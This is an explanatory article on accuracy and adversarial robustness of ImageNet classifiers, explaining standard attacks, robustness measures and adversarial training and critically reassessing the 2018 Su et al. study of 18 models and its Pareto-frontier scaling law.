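# Accuracy and adversarial robustness across ImageNet architectures, and the Pareto frontier as a design criterion

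## Image classifiers, adversarial attacks and the Pareto frontier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Since 2012 the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Developers usually compare these networks by clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its correct answers when somebody deliberately alters the pixels. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used results from 18 models to argue that designers should judge new architectures on both properties, against a frontier of the best available trade-offs between them.

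### ImageNet and the architecture families

Researchers usually test image classifiers on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and researchers report their results on the validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class gets the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class is among the five highest. Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each input is a list of 150,528 numbers, and that length matters for robustness.

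An architecture family is a group of networks built from the same kind of block at different sizes. AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, followed by fully connected ones. It has 60 million parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 56.9%. VGG (2014) extends the same plan to 16 or 19 layers and uses only 3×3 filters. Inception (2014 onwards) runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. Its first version reaches 69.8% with 6.7 million parameters. VGG-16 reaches 71.5% but has 138 million parameters, about twenty times as many. ResNet (2015) adds shortcut connections around its blocks, so that each block learns only a correction to its input, which makes networks of 50, 101 or 152 layers trainable. DenseNet (2017) connects every layer in a block to all the later ones.

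MobileNet (2017) is a family of networks designed for phones. It splits each convolution into a filter per channel and a 1×1 step that mixes the channels with little computation. The smallest version that Su and colleagues tested has only 0.5 million parameters and 41.5% accuracy. NASNet (2017) came from an automated search in which a reinforcement learning program chose the network's building block on a small dataset. The designers then transferred the block to ImageNet, where the network reached 82.7% accuracy.

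The Vision Transformer, or ViT (2020), drops convolution almost entirely. It cuts the image into square patches, often of 16×16 pixels, and uses self-attention to update each patch with a learned weighted average over all the patches. Swin (2021) restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. XCiT (2021) computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, which reduces the computation needed for large images. ConvNeXt (2022) is a convolutional network again, a ResNet modified step by step with choices borrowed from transformers, such as larger filters and fewer activation functions.

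### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

To state this formally, let $f(x)_c$ be the score that the classifier gives to class $c$ for image $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. In the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for their benchmark of defended models, a perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

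$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

The altered image $x+\delta$ is then an adversarial example. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the attacker may make, and together with what the attacker knows about the model it makes up the threat model. Almost all of the ImageNet literature takes $\Delta$ to be every perturbation whose size stays within a budget, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, under one of two norms:

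$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An ℓ∞ budget limits how much the attacker can change each pixel value, but lets the attacker change all of them. With an ℓ2 budget, the limit applies to the Euclidean norm of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many.

The common ImageNet budget is ε = 4/255 under ℓ∞. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. Under this budget, each colour value can rise or fall by at most four levels, or 1.6% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. These changes are small enough that the right label for the picture should not change. Budgets under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 are not interchangeable. An attacker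 who changes all 150,528 values by the full 4/255 makes a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, whereas dedicated ℓ2 attacks on normally trained networks often need a length of less than 1.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on their own model and tries them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of adversarial examples also fool networks trained from scratch with different settings, or even on a separate half of the data, which makes transfer attacks possible.

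An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular class $t$. The choice of target greatly affects the distortion required, so distortions from two studies are comparable only if the targets match. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked a ResNet-50 with the Carlini-Wagner method described below. The average ℓ2 distortion was 0.212 when the target was the runner-up class, 0.647 for a random class and 0.767 for the least likely class.

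### FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the training loss $J(\theta,x,y)$, which is high when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

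$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

For a targeted attack, one puts $t$ in place of $y$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

To explain why such a small step works, Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear score $w\cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. The most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The budget ε does not depend on $n$, but the shift grows in proportion to $n$, so with 150,528 inputs, many invisible changes add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In their example, a perturbation the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label that GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, gave to a photograph.

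A single step is cheap but crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Iterated FGSM (I-FGSM) and its close relative projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps:

1. Start from the original image (I-FGSM) or from a random point within the budget (the usual form of PGD).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
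4. Clip each value back to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the clipping,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{k},y))\big).$$

When Su and colleagues chose target classes at random, FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time, while ten iterations of I-FGSM had a high success rate on every model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether the starting point affects PGD's result. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny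 photographs in ten classes), so applying the conjecture to ImageNet is an extrapolation.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of doing the most damage within a budget, their attack looks for the smallest change that does the damage at all. Its ℓ2 version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

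Here $Z$ is the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function converts to probabilities. With κ = 0, $g$ is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target, and it drops to zero once the target's logit is the highest. With a larger κ, the target's logit must exceed the others by a wider margin. For an untargeted attack, the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) replaces the inner difference with the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others.

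To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes the altered image as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimises over an unconstrained $w$. It sets the constant $c$ by binary search, because the label stays unchanged if $c$ is too small, and the optimiser does too little to limit the size of the change if $c$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They then rounded the result to whole pixel levels, since perturbations this small can otherwise vanish when the image is saved. Of the seven candidates they tested for $g$, the worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had mostly used, which gave distortions about three times as large as the best candidate did.

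Each attack is strong in the norm it was designed for. On ResNet-50 with random targets, Weng and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.647 for Carlini-Wagner and 2.098 for I-FGSM. Under ℓ∞, I-FGSM had the smaller average distortion, at 0.012 compared with 0.025 for Carlini-Wagner.

### The CLEVER score

A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size can fool a classifier, but not that every smaller change would fail. Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) to estimate a lower bound on the smallest fooling change without running an attack. The estimate starts from the margin by which the predicted class outscores a rival class. The label can flip only when the margin reaches zero, so if the margin is 3 and can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can flip it. The margin can be computed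 directly, but its steepest slope near the image has to be estimated, because a space of 150,528 dimensions is too large to search exhaustively. CLEVER samples 1,024 random points around the image, records the largest gradient norm among them, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard form for the maxima of bounded quantities, to the 500 maxima and takes the upper end point of the fitted curve as the steepest slope. The score is the margin divided by that slope, capped at the radius of the sampled region. Because the score only estimates a lower bound, it can be too high. For 15 to 25% of the images on Inception-v3, depending on the target, the ℓ2 score exceeded the distortion that the Carlini-Wagner attack had already achieved, so it was not a valid lower bound. This happened for at most 4% of the images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

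### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Every method so far except plain transfer relies on the target's gradients. Gradient masking makes those gradients useless, so the attack fails and the model looks robust even though adversarial examples still exist. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a minimal example, in which a staircase function placed before a fragile network rounds every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. 8-bit images pass through unchanged, so clean accuracy stays the same. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero. FGSM uses the sign of that gradient as its step, so it does not change the image, and measured robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. CLEVER fails too, because all the slopes it samples are zero.

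Anyone who knows about the staircase can easily correct for it by computing the gradient as if the function were not there. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) added this correction to the CLEVER score and tested it on a 121-layer DenseNet. Real cases of masking are harder to spot. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack then succeeded on 100% of images. Distillation had made the logits so large that the softmax saturated and its gradient rounded to zero, and their attack avoided this by using a loss computed directly on the logits. Masking also comes in degrees, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) emphasises, so a model's score may be due partly to real robustness and partly to a weak attack.

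AutoAttack is the field's standard answer to this problem. Croce and Hein assembled it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) from four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same search with nine target classes on the "difference of logits ratio", a loss that does not change when all logits grow by a common factor.
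- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest fooling perturbation, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients: it tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Square Attack is included because a model that masks its gradients may stop the three gradient-based attacks but not this one. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Talluri also cites an attack that outdid AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop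 from their leaderboard because no standard test evaluates them reliably.

### Distortion and robust accuracy

Researchers measure robustness in two ways. The first is distortion, the size of the smallest change to an image that fools the model, averaged over images. The Carlini-Wagner attack estimates this directly, while I-FGSM requires a binary search over ε. The second is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly when an attack can change each image by up to a fixed amount. Computing either measure exactly is intractable for networks of this size, so researchers estimate both with attacks, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness.

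Average distortion and accuracy at a fixed attack budget can rank models differently. Suppose models P and Q both label the same four images correctly, and the smallest changes that fool them, in levels of 1/255, are 1, 1, 1 and 9 for P and 3, 3, 4 and 4 for Q. Q is more robust by average distortion, 3.5 to 3, but a budget of 4/255 is enough to fool Q on all four images and P on only three.

Distortion studies normally leave out images that a model misclassifies before any attack, whereas robust accuracy counts them as failures. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, so a more accurate model has a higher limit. The two measures also suit different models. Weng and colleagues found average ℓ∞ distortions of 0.010 to 0.012, or roughly three levels out of 255, for normally trained Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet models attacked with random targets. At a budget of four levels,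 such models classify almost no images correctly, so robust accuracy hardly separates them. Comparing them requires measuring distortion or using a much smaller budget.

### Adversarial training

To get a robust accuracy well above zero at 4/255, developers train for it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

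The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most for given weights. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of training images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so the method takes several times as much computation as normal training.

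What the model learns depends on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But training against a single-step attack can also lead a network to curve its loss surface so that one linear step no longer finds adversarial examples that still exist, which is another case of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the inner attack and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack they tested. The training objective only covers perturbations in the chosen set $\Delta$, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside that set.

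### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

With two scores per model there is usually no single best model. Write $a$ for clean accuracy and $r$ for robustness, both better when higher. Model $i$ dominates model $j$ if

$$a_i \ge a_j, \quad r_i \ge r_j, \quad \text{and at least one of the two is strict.}$$

The Pareto frontier of a set of models consists of those that no other model in the set dominates. Here are five invented models:

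| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 30% |
| B | 79% | 41% |
| C | 76% | 38% |
| D | 74% | 52% |
| E | 70% | 50% |

One can find the frontier by hand by going down the list from the highest clean accuracy and tracking the best robust accuracy so far. If two models tie on clean accuracy, the more robust one comes first. A model is on the frontier if it beats the best robust accuracy among the models before it. A is on the frontier because no model has higher clean accuracy, and it sets the best robust accuracy at 30%. B raises that to 41%. C reaches only 38%, so B is better on both measures. D raises the best to 52%, and E falls short of that, so D dominates E. The frontier is therefore A, B and D. Moving from A to B loses 3 points of clean accuracy and gains 11 points of robust accuracy, while moving from B to D loses 5 points of clean accuracy for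 another 11. Which of the three to use depends on how much the user values a point of each kind of accuracy.

Whether a model is on the frontier depends on which models are compared and which measures are used. If someone publishes a model F with 80% accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, B leaves the frontier although B itself has not changed. If C has 5 million parameters and the others have at least 25 million, adding small size as a third measure puts C on the frontier, because B no longer dominates it. Rescaling an axis, for instance by plotting the logarithm of the error rate instead of accuracy, does not change which models are on the frontier, because dominance depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing robust accuracy with distortion can change that order, as in the example of models P and Q, and so may change the frontier.

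## The 2018 study of 18 ImageNet models

### The 2016 comparison of eight networks

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) reached the opposite conclusion to Su and colleagues, finding that more accurate networks were harder to fool. They compared eight convolutional networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, two versions of GoogLeNet from different research groups, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Top-1 error on the validation images ranged from 43.2% for AlexNet to 25.1% for ResNet-152. They tested every network on the same 10,000 training images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, choosing only images that all eight networks classified correctly.

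Rozsa and colleagues used three attacks, each of which computes a gradient at the original image and then moves the image in one fixed direction until the label changes. The first attack uses the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, and the second uses the raw gradient. The third, called hot/cold, lowers the score of the correct class while raising the score of the closest wrong class. For each successful attack, they recorded the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size of the change and a score for how similar the two images look to a person. More accurate networks generally required larger changes. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the raw-gradient attack had to change some pixel values by nine levels out of 255 to fool ResNet-152, by five to fool ResNet-50, and by one to fool VGG-16. Rozsa and colleagues believed that accurate networks learn features that separate the classes more clearly, which would improve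 both accuracy and robustness.

The attacks used weaken the evidence for this result. Moving an image along one straight line measures the distance to a wrong label only in that direction, and the distance may be much shorter in another. If a network's gradient changes direction quickly as the image changes, the first gradient is a poor guide, and the network looks more robust than it is. Using training images may also affect the result, because networks that fit their training data closely tend to be unusually confident on it. Either effect could favour the deeper and more accurate networks.

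### How Su and colleagues measured robustness

Su and colleagues presented their study at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2018. They do not cite the 2016 comparison, and their design differs in nearly every respect. They tested 18 publicly available models from seven families: one AlexNet, two VGGs, five Inception networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets, three MobileNets and one NASNet. They drew 1,000 images at random from the validation set and, for each model, excluded those it misclassified before any attack.

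Su and colleagues attacked each remaining image three times, once without a target, once with a random target class, and once with the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. They used I-FGSM to measure ℓ∞ distortion and the Carlini-Wagner attack to measure ℓ2 distortion. For each attack, they ran a binary search over its main setting to look for the smallest distortion that still succeeded. Both attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of images for every model, which makes the average distortions easier to compare. If many attacks had failed, leaving them out of the averages would have removed the most resistant images and made a robust model look weaker. They also computed CLEVER scores, which take a lot of computation, on 100 of the images.

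A fourth attack, EAD-L1, works like Carlini-Wagner but adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Success rates can mislead when either attack is run with a larger confidence margin κ. At κ = 40, attacks on a MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy almost never succeeded, although it was one of the easiest of the 18 models to fool as measured by distortion. The range of raw class scores differs between networks, so a gap of 40 between two scores can be easy to reach in one network and almost impossible in another. Su and colleagues therefore compare the models by distortion.

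Least-likely targets are useful because a random target may be closely related to the correct class. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, for example, and an accurate model might look fragile only because it distinguishes them so finely that a small change can move an image from one breed to another. Su and colleagues discuss this problem in response to Stock and Cissé's *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), which treats such sensitivity as a strength. To check that least-likely targets avoid the problem, Su and colleagues measured distances in WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns from which ImageNet takes its classes. Using Inception-v1, they found that 96.6% of the least-likely targets were more than five links from the correct class.

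Leaving out misclassified images creates a different problem, because each model is then tested on a different set. About 830 of 1,000 images remain for NASNet, which has 82.7% accuracy, but only about 415 for the smallest MobileNet, which has 41.5%. Those 415 are probably the easier images, which need larger changes to fool a model, so the selection may make inaccurate models look more robust than they are. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the I-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner measurements on the 327 images that all 18 models classify correctly, and robustness still tended to fall as accuracy rose.

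Their correction for image size is less satisfactory. Su and colleagues divided every ℓ2 distortion by the number of pixels because the networks take inputs of different sizes. But if an attack changes each of $n$ values by the same amount $d$, the ℓ2 distortion is $d\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by $n$ leaves $d/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as the image grows. The version of NASNet with 82.7% accuracy takes images 331 pixels wide, so its corrected distortion would be about a third lower than that of a network with 224-pixel inputs that needs the same change per value. The ℓ∞ distortions are the safer basis for comparing models because they need no such correction.

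### The fitted frontier

Su and colleagues did not fit a line to all 18 models. They used only the six that they place on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and robustness:

- AlexNet, with 56.9% top-1 accuracy
- VGG 19, with 71.1%
- VGG 16, with 71.5%
- ResNet-v2-152, a later version of the 152-layer ResNet, with 77.8%
- Inception-ResNet-v2, an Inception network with ResNet's shortcut connections, with 80.4%
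- NASNet, with 82.7%

Across these six they found that robustness falls roughly in a straight line when they plot it against the logarithm of the classification error:

$$\text{distortion} = a + b\,\ln(1-\text{acc}).$$

They call this a linear scaling law. The table gives their three fits for random targets, the value each fit gives for the least and most accurate models on the frontier, and the accuracy at which each line reaches zero.

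| Robustness measure | Fitted line | AlexNet | NASNet | Zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distortion (I-FGSM) | [2.9·ln(1−acc) + 6.2]×10⁻² | 0.038 | 0.011 | 88.2% |
| ℓ2 distortion per pixel (Carlini-Wagner) | [1.1·ln(1−acc) + 2.1]×10⁻⁵ | 1.17×10⁻⁵ | 0.17×10⁻⁵ | 85.2% |
| ℓ2 CLEVER score per pixel | [4.6·ln(1−acc) + 12.5]×10⁻⁶ | 0.86×10⁻⁵ | 0.44×10⁻⁵ | 93.4% |

The first entry for AlexNet is calculated from its error rate of 0.431, whose natural logarithm is −0.842. Multiplying by 2.9 gives −2.44, adding 6.2 gives 3.76, and multiplying by 10⁻² gives 0.038, a change of nearly ten levels out of 255 in the most altered pixel value. The same calculation for NASNet gives 0.011, or a little under three levels.

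Because the line is linear in the logarithm of the error, halving the error lowers the distortion by the same amount each time, 2.9 × ln 2 × 10⁻², or about 0.020. Su and colleagues put this at roughly 60% of AlexNet's distortion; it is 53% of the fitted value for AlexNet. If a model on the line went from 60% to 80% accuracy, its distortion would drop from 0.035 to 0.015. Halving the error again, to reach 90% accuracy, would give a distortion of −0.005, which is impossible because distortion can't be negative.

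The ℓ∞ line reaches zero at an error of exp(−6.2/2.9), or 11.8%, which corresponds to 88.2% accuracy. Later classifiers have passed that level without their distortions vanishing. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if the correct class leads by any margin, a small enough change won't alter the label. The true relation must therefore flatten out before the line reaches zero, and the formula can't forecast the distortions of more accurate models. The point where each line reaches zero is also uncertain, because the published coefficients have only two or three significant figures. Rounding alone allows the ℓ2 line to reach zero anywhere between about 83% and 87% accuracy, and NASNet is almost at the lower end of that range.

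The table contains another inconsistency. The CLEVER score is an estimated lower bound, so it should not exceed the distortion of a successful attack, but for NASNet the fitted score is more than twice the fitted Carlini-Wagner distortion. The two lines cross at about 73% accuracy, and the fitted score is the larger of the two above that point. Rounding cannot explain a gap as large as NASNet's. Either at least one of the lines passes far from NASNet's measured point, or CLEVER overestimates the robustness of the most accurate networks, as Weng and colleagues had found on some images for Inception-v3. Both lines fall along the frontier, but from AlexNet to NASNet the fitted attack distortion drops by 86% and the fitted CLEVER score by only 49%.

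For the 327 shared images, the ℓ2 fit is [9.0·ln(1−acc) + 17.3]×10⁻⁶. The difference between AlexNet and NASNet on this fit is about a fifth smaller than on the main one, so image selection seems to explain only a small part of the slope. The ℓ∞ fit for the same images, [4.3·ln(1−acc) + 8.5]×10⁻², is steeper than the main one, so the slopes for the two norms change in opposite directions. Su and colleagues report the same ℓ∞ equation for their experiment with least-likely targets on the full set of images. Two different experiments could produce the same coefficients, but a copying error is at least as likely, so the ℓ∞ numbers from both checks may be unreliable.

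With least-likely targets, the ℓ2 fit is [1.5·ln(1−acc) + 2.7]×10⁻⁵, which again falls as accuracy rises. Su and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because accurate models are more sensitive to fine differences, such as those between dog breeds, and so smaller perturbations can change their predictions. Confusion between neighbouring classes can't be the whole reason, because the trade-off also appears with least-likely targets, nearly all of which have little to do with the correct class.

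### Whether the slope shows a trade-off

Su and colleagues conclude from these fits that better accuracy generally reduces robustness. The downward slope alone is not evidence for this, because it follows from how they selected the six models. On any Pareto frontier, a more accurate model must be less robust, since otherwise it would dominate the less accurate one. A regression on frontier models therefore gives a negative slope for any set of classifiers, even one in which accuracy and robustness are unrelated. The measurements could only show how steep the line is and how closely the models follow it.

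The number of models on the frontier is weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If the two properties were unrelated across 18 independently chosen models, the frontier would contain on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/18 models, or about 3.5, and it would contain six or more about 8% of the time. The actual frontier has six, but two of them, VGG 16 and VGG 19, are nearly the same network. Counting them as one leaves five frontier models out of 17, and five or more would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

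The models below the frontier are evidence against a general rule that less accurate models are more robust. MobileNet-0.50-160, the MobileNet with the κ = 40 result, has half the standard number of channels and takes images 160 pixels wide. At its accuracy of 59.1%, the fitted frontier is at an ℓ∞ distortion of about 0.036, but the model's measured robustness is among the lowest of the 18. VGG 16 is 12 points more accurate and also more robust. The smallest MobileNet is the least accurate model in the study and is not robust either, and AlexNet is better on both measures.

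None of the 18 networks in the plots combined an accuracy near NASNet's with a distortion near AlexNet's. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) reproduces the plots as evidence for a broader claim, that robustness falls as accuracy rises whichever attack one uses, and treats this as support for a theoretical limit on having both. Such a limit could explain the plots, but they could equally have arisen because, up to 2017, designers of ImageNet models had worked on accuracy and hardly anyone had tried to improve both.

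Within families, the relation runs the other way. Su and colleagues report that ℓ∞ distortion rises slightly with depth among the ResNets, the DenseNets and the Inception networks. The deeper ResNets and Inception networks are also more accurate, and the shallowest DenseNet is the least accurate of its family. The Inception networks are the clearest case because they cover the widest range of accuracy of the three, from 69.8% for Inception-v1 to 80.4% for Inception-ResNet-v2. If the scaling law described what happens when a design becomes more accurate, ℓ∞ distortion should have dropped by almost half over that range, from 0.027 to 0.015. It rose slightly instead, so the fall along the frontier comes from moving between families, which differ in much besides accuracy.

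The rise in robustness with depth agrees with the 2016 comparison, in which ResNet-152 was harder to fool than ResNet-50. The two studies disagree when comparing different architecture families. Rozsa and colleagues found ResNet-152 harder to fool than VGG-16, whereas Su and colleagues place both VGG-16 and ResNet-v2-152 on the frontier, which means the less accurate VGG-16 must be more robust. The studies used different ResNet versions and different attacks. The 2018 result deserves more trust on this comparison because I-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner recompute the gradient at each step and can find smaller perturbations that a search along a single straight line misses.

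The slope of the fitted line depends largely on AlexNet, which has an accuracy of 56.9%, while the other five frontier models are between 71.1% and 82.7%. A point's leverage is how far the fitted line moves at that point, as a fraction of any change in the point's value. For an ordinary least-squares line through six points, the average leverage is 0.33. AlexNet's is 0.68, and the next highest is NASNet's at 0.44. If AlexNet's measured distortion were higher by 0.010, or two and a half levels out of 255, the coefficient of the logarithm would rise by about a third, from 2.9 to about 3.9.

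AlexNet also differs from the other models in ways unrelated to its accuracy. Su and colleagues took the accuracy figures from three collections of ready-made models. Fourteen came from Google's TensorFlow-Slim library, the three DenseNets' from a separate repository, and AlexNet's from the model collection of Caffe, an older software package. They don't describe a common training procedure for the 18 models. Data augmentation, regularisation and the length of training changed a good deal between 2012 and 2017, and each can affect how much an image must change before a model mislabels it. Because the study compares finished models, it can't separate the effect of AlexNet's design on its robustness from the effect of its training. Later studies of larger collections of models have not all found the same sign for the correlation.

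### The evidence on architecture and size

Su and colleagues' second main claim is that architecture matters more for robustness than size does. They illustrate it with AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters and is the most robust of the 18 models, and MobileNet-0.50-160, which has about 1.4 million and is more vulnerable on every measure. This pair is a poor illustration because the larger model is also the more robust one, as we would expect if size alone determined robustness.

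Other pairs from the same study show more clearly that parameter count can't explain the differences in robustness between families. ResNet-v2-152 has 60.6 million parameters, almost exactly as many as AlexNet, but the fitted ℓ∞ distortion at its accuracy is 0.018, compared with 0.038 for AlexNet, which makes it about half as robust. VGG 16 has 138 million parameters, more than twice as many as AlexNet, and is also less robust than AlexNet. However, these pairs differ in training recipe as well as in architecture.

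The better part of the argument is that members of one family have similar robustness despite large differences in size. How much this shows depends on the family:

| Family | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG (2 models) | 138 to 144 | 71.1 to 71.5% |
| ResNet-v2 (3) | 25.7 to 60.6 | 75.6 to 77.8% |
| DenseNet (3) | 8.2 to 29.0 | 74.9 to 77.6% |
| Inception (5) | 6.7 to 56.1 | 69.8 to 80.4% |
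| MobileNet (3) | 0.5 to 4.3 | 41.5 to 70.9% |

The two VGGs are too close in size for us to tell from their similar robustness whether size matters. The largest ResNet has about 2.4 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the largest DenseNet has about 3.5 times as many as the smallest. The Inception networks provide the most useful test because the largest has more than eight times as many parameters as the smallest. They also vary more in design than the other families. The filters and their arrangement changed between versions, and the largest network adds shortcut connections. AlexNet and NASNet are the only members of their families, so they can't show whether models in the same family cluster.

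Even comparisons within a family do not isolate the effect of size, because adding layers increases both depth and parameter count, and the MobileNets also differ in input resolution. Models in a family also usually come from the same developers and use a similar training recipe, so a shared recipe would produce the same clusters as a shared architecture. The study makes it very unlikely that parameter count alone determines robustness, but it does not estimate how much robustness extra parameters would add to a fixed design under fixed training, which later studies of size have tried to measure.

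The benefit of depth is small, and Su and colleagues claim it only for ℓ∞ distortion. They relate it to Mądry and colleagues' finding that a larger network was more robust on MNIST. That work was mainly about networks trained to resist attacks, which can use extra capacity because they have to classify altered images correctly as well as the originals. The 18 models had no such training, so the two results may have different causes.

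### Transfer between the models

Su and colleagues also ran transfer attacks from each model to each of the other 17, a total of 306 ordered pairs. They counted how often untargeted attacks made the second model give a wrong label, and how often targeted attacks put the attacker's chosen class among its five highest scores. Resizing an adversarial image weakens it considerably, so they cropped images that were too large for the second model and added a white border to those that were too small.

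Untargeted attacks transferred far more often than targeted ones. FGSM, the crudest attack, transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, EAD-L1 and Carlini-Wagner. Running I-FGSM for fewer iterations also improved transfer. Rozsa and colleagues, who had also found that FGSM transferred best of their three attacks, suggested that this happens because taking the sign of the gradient changes every pixel value by the same amount. Some of the changes that hardly affect the first network then affect another. An attack that finds the smallest change needed to fool one model leaves out these extra changes.

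Most adversarial images transferred well only within their own architecture family. Among the VGGs, the ResNets and the DenseNets, I-FGSM images that fooled a network of one depth fooled those of other depths almost 100% of the time, but their success rates on other architectures were often much lower. These rates were measured at ε = 0.3, which allows easily visible changes of up to 76 levels out of 255 in each pixel value. Rozsa and colleagues used the smallest changes that fooled the source network and found the same pattern at much lower rates. Of the FGSM images built on VGG-16, 29% also fooled VGG-19, and of those built on ResNet-101, 12% also fooled ResNet-50. They judged the threat from transfer to be moderate at most, but the 2018 results show that it is much greater when an attacker doesn't need to keep the changes invisible.

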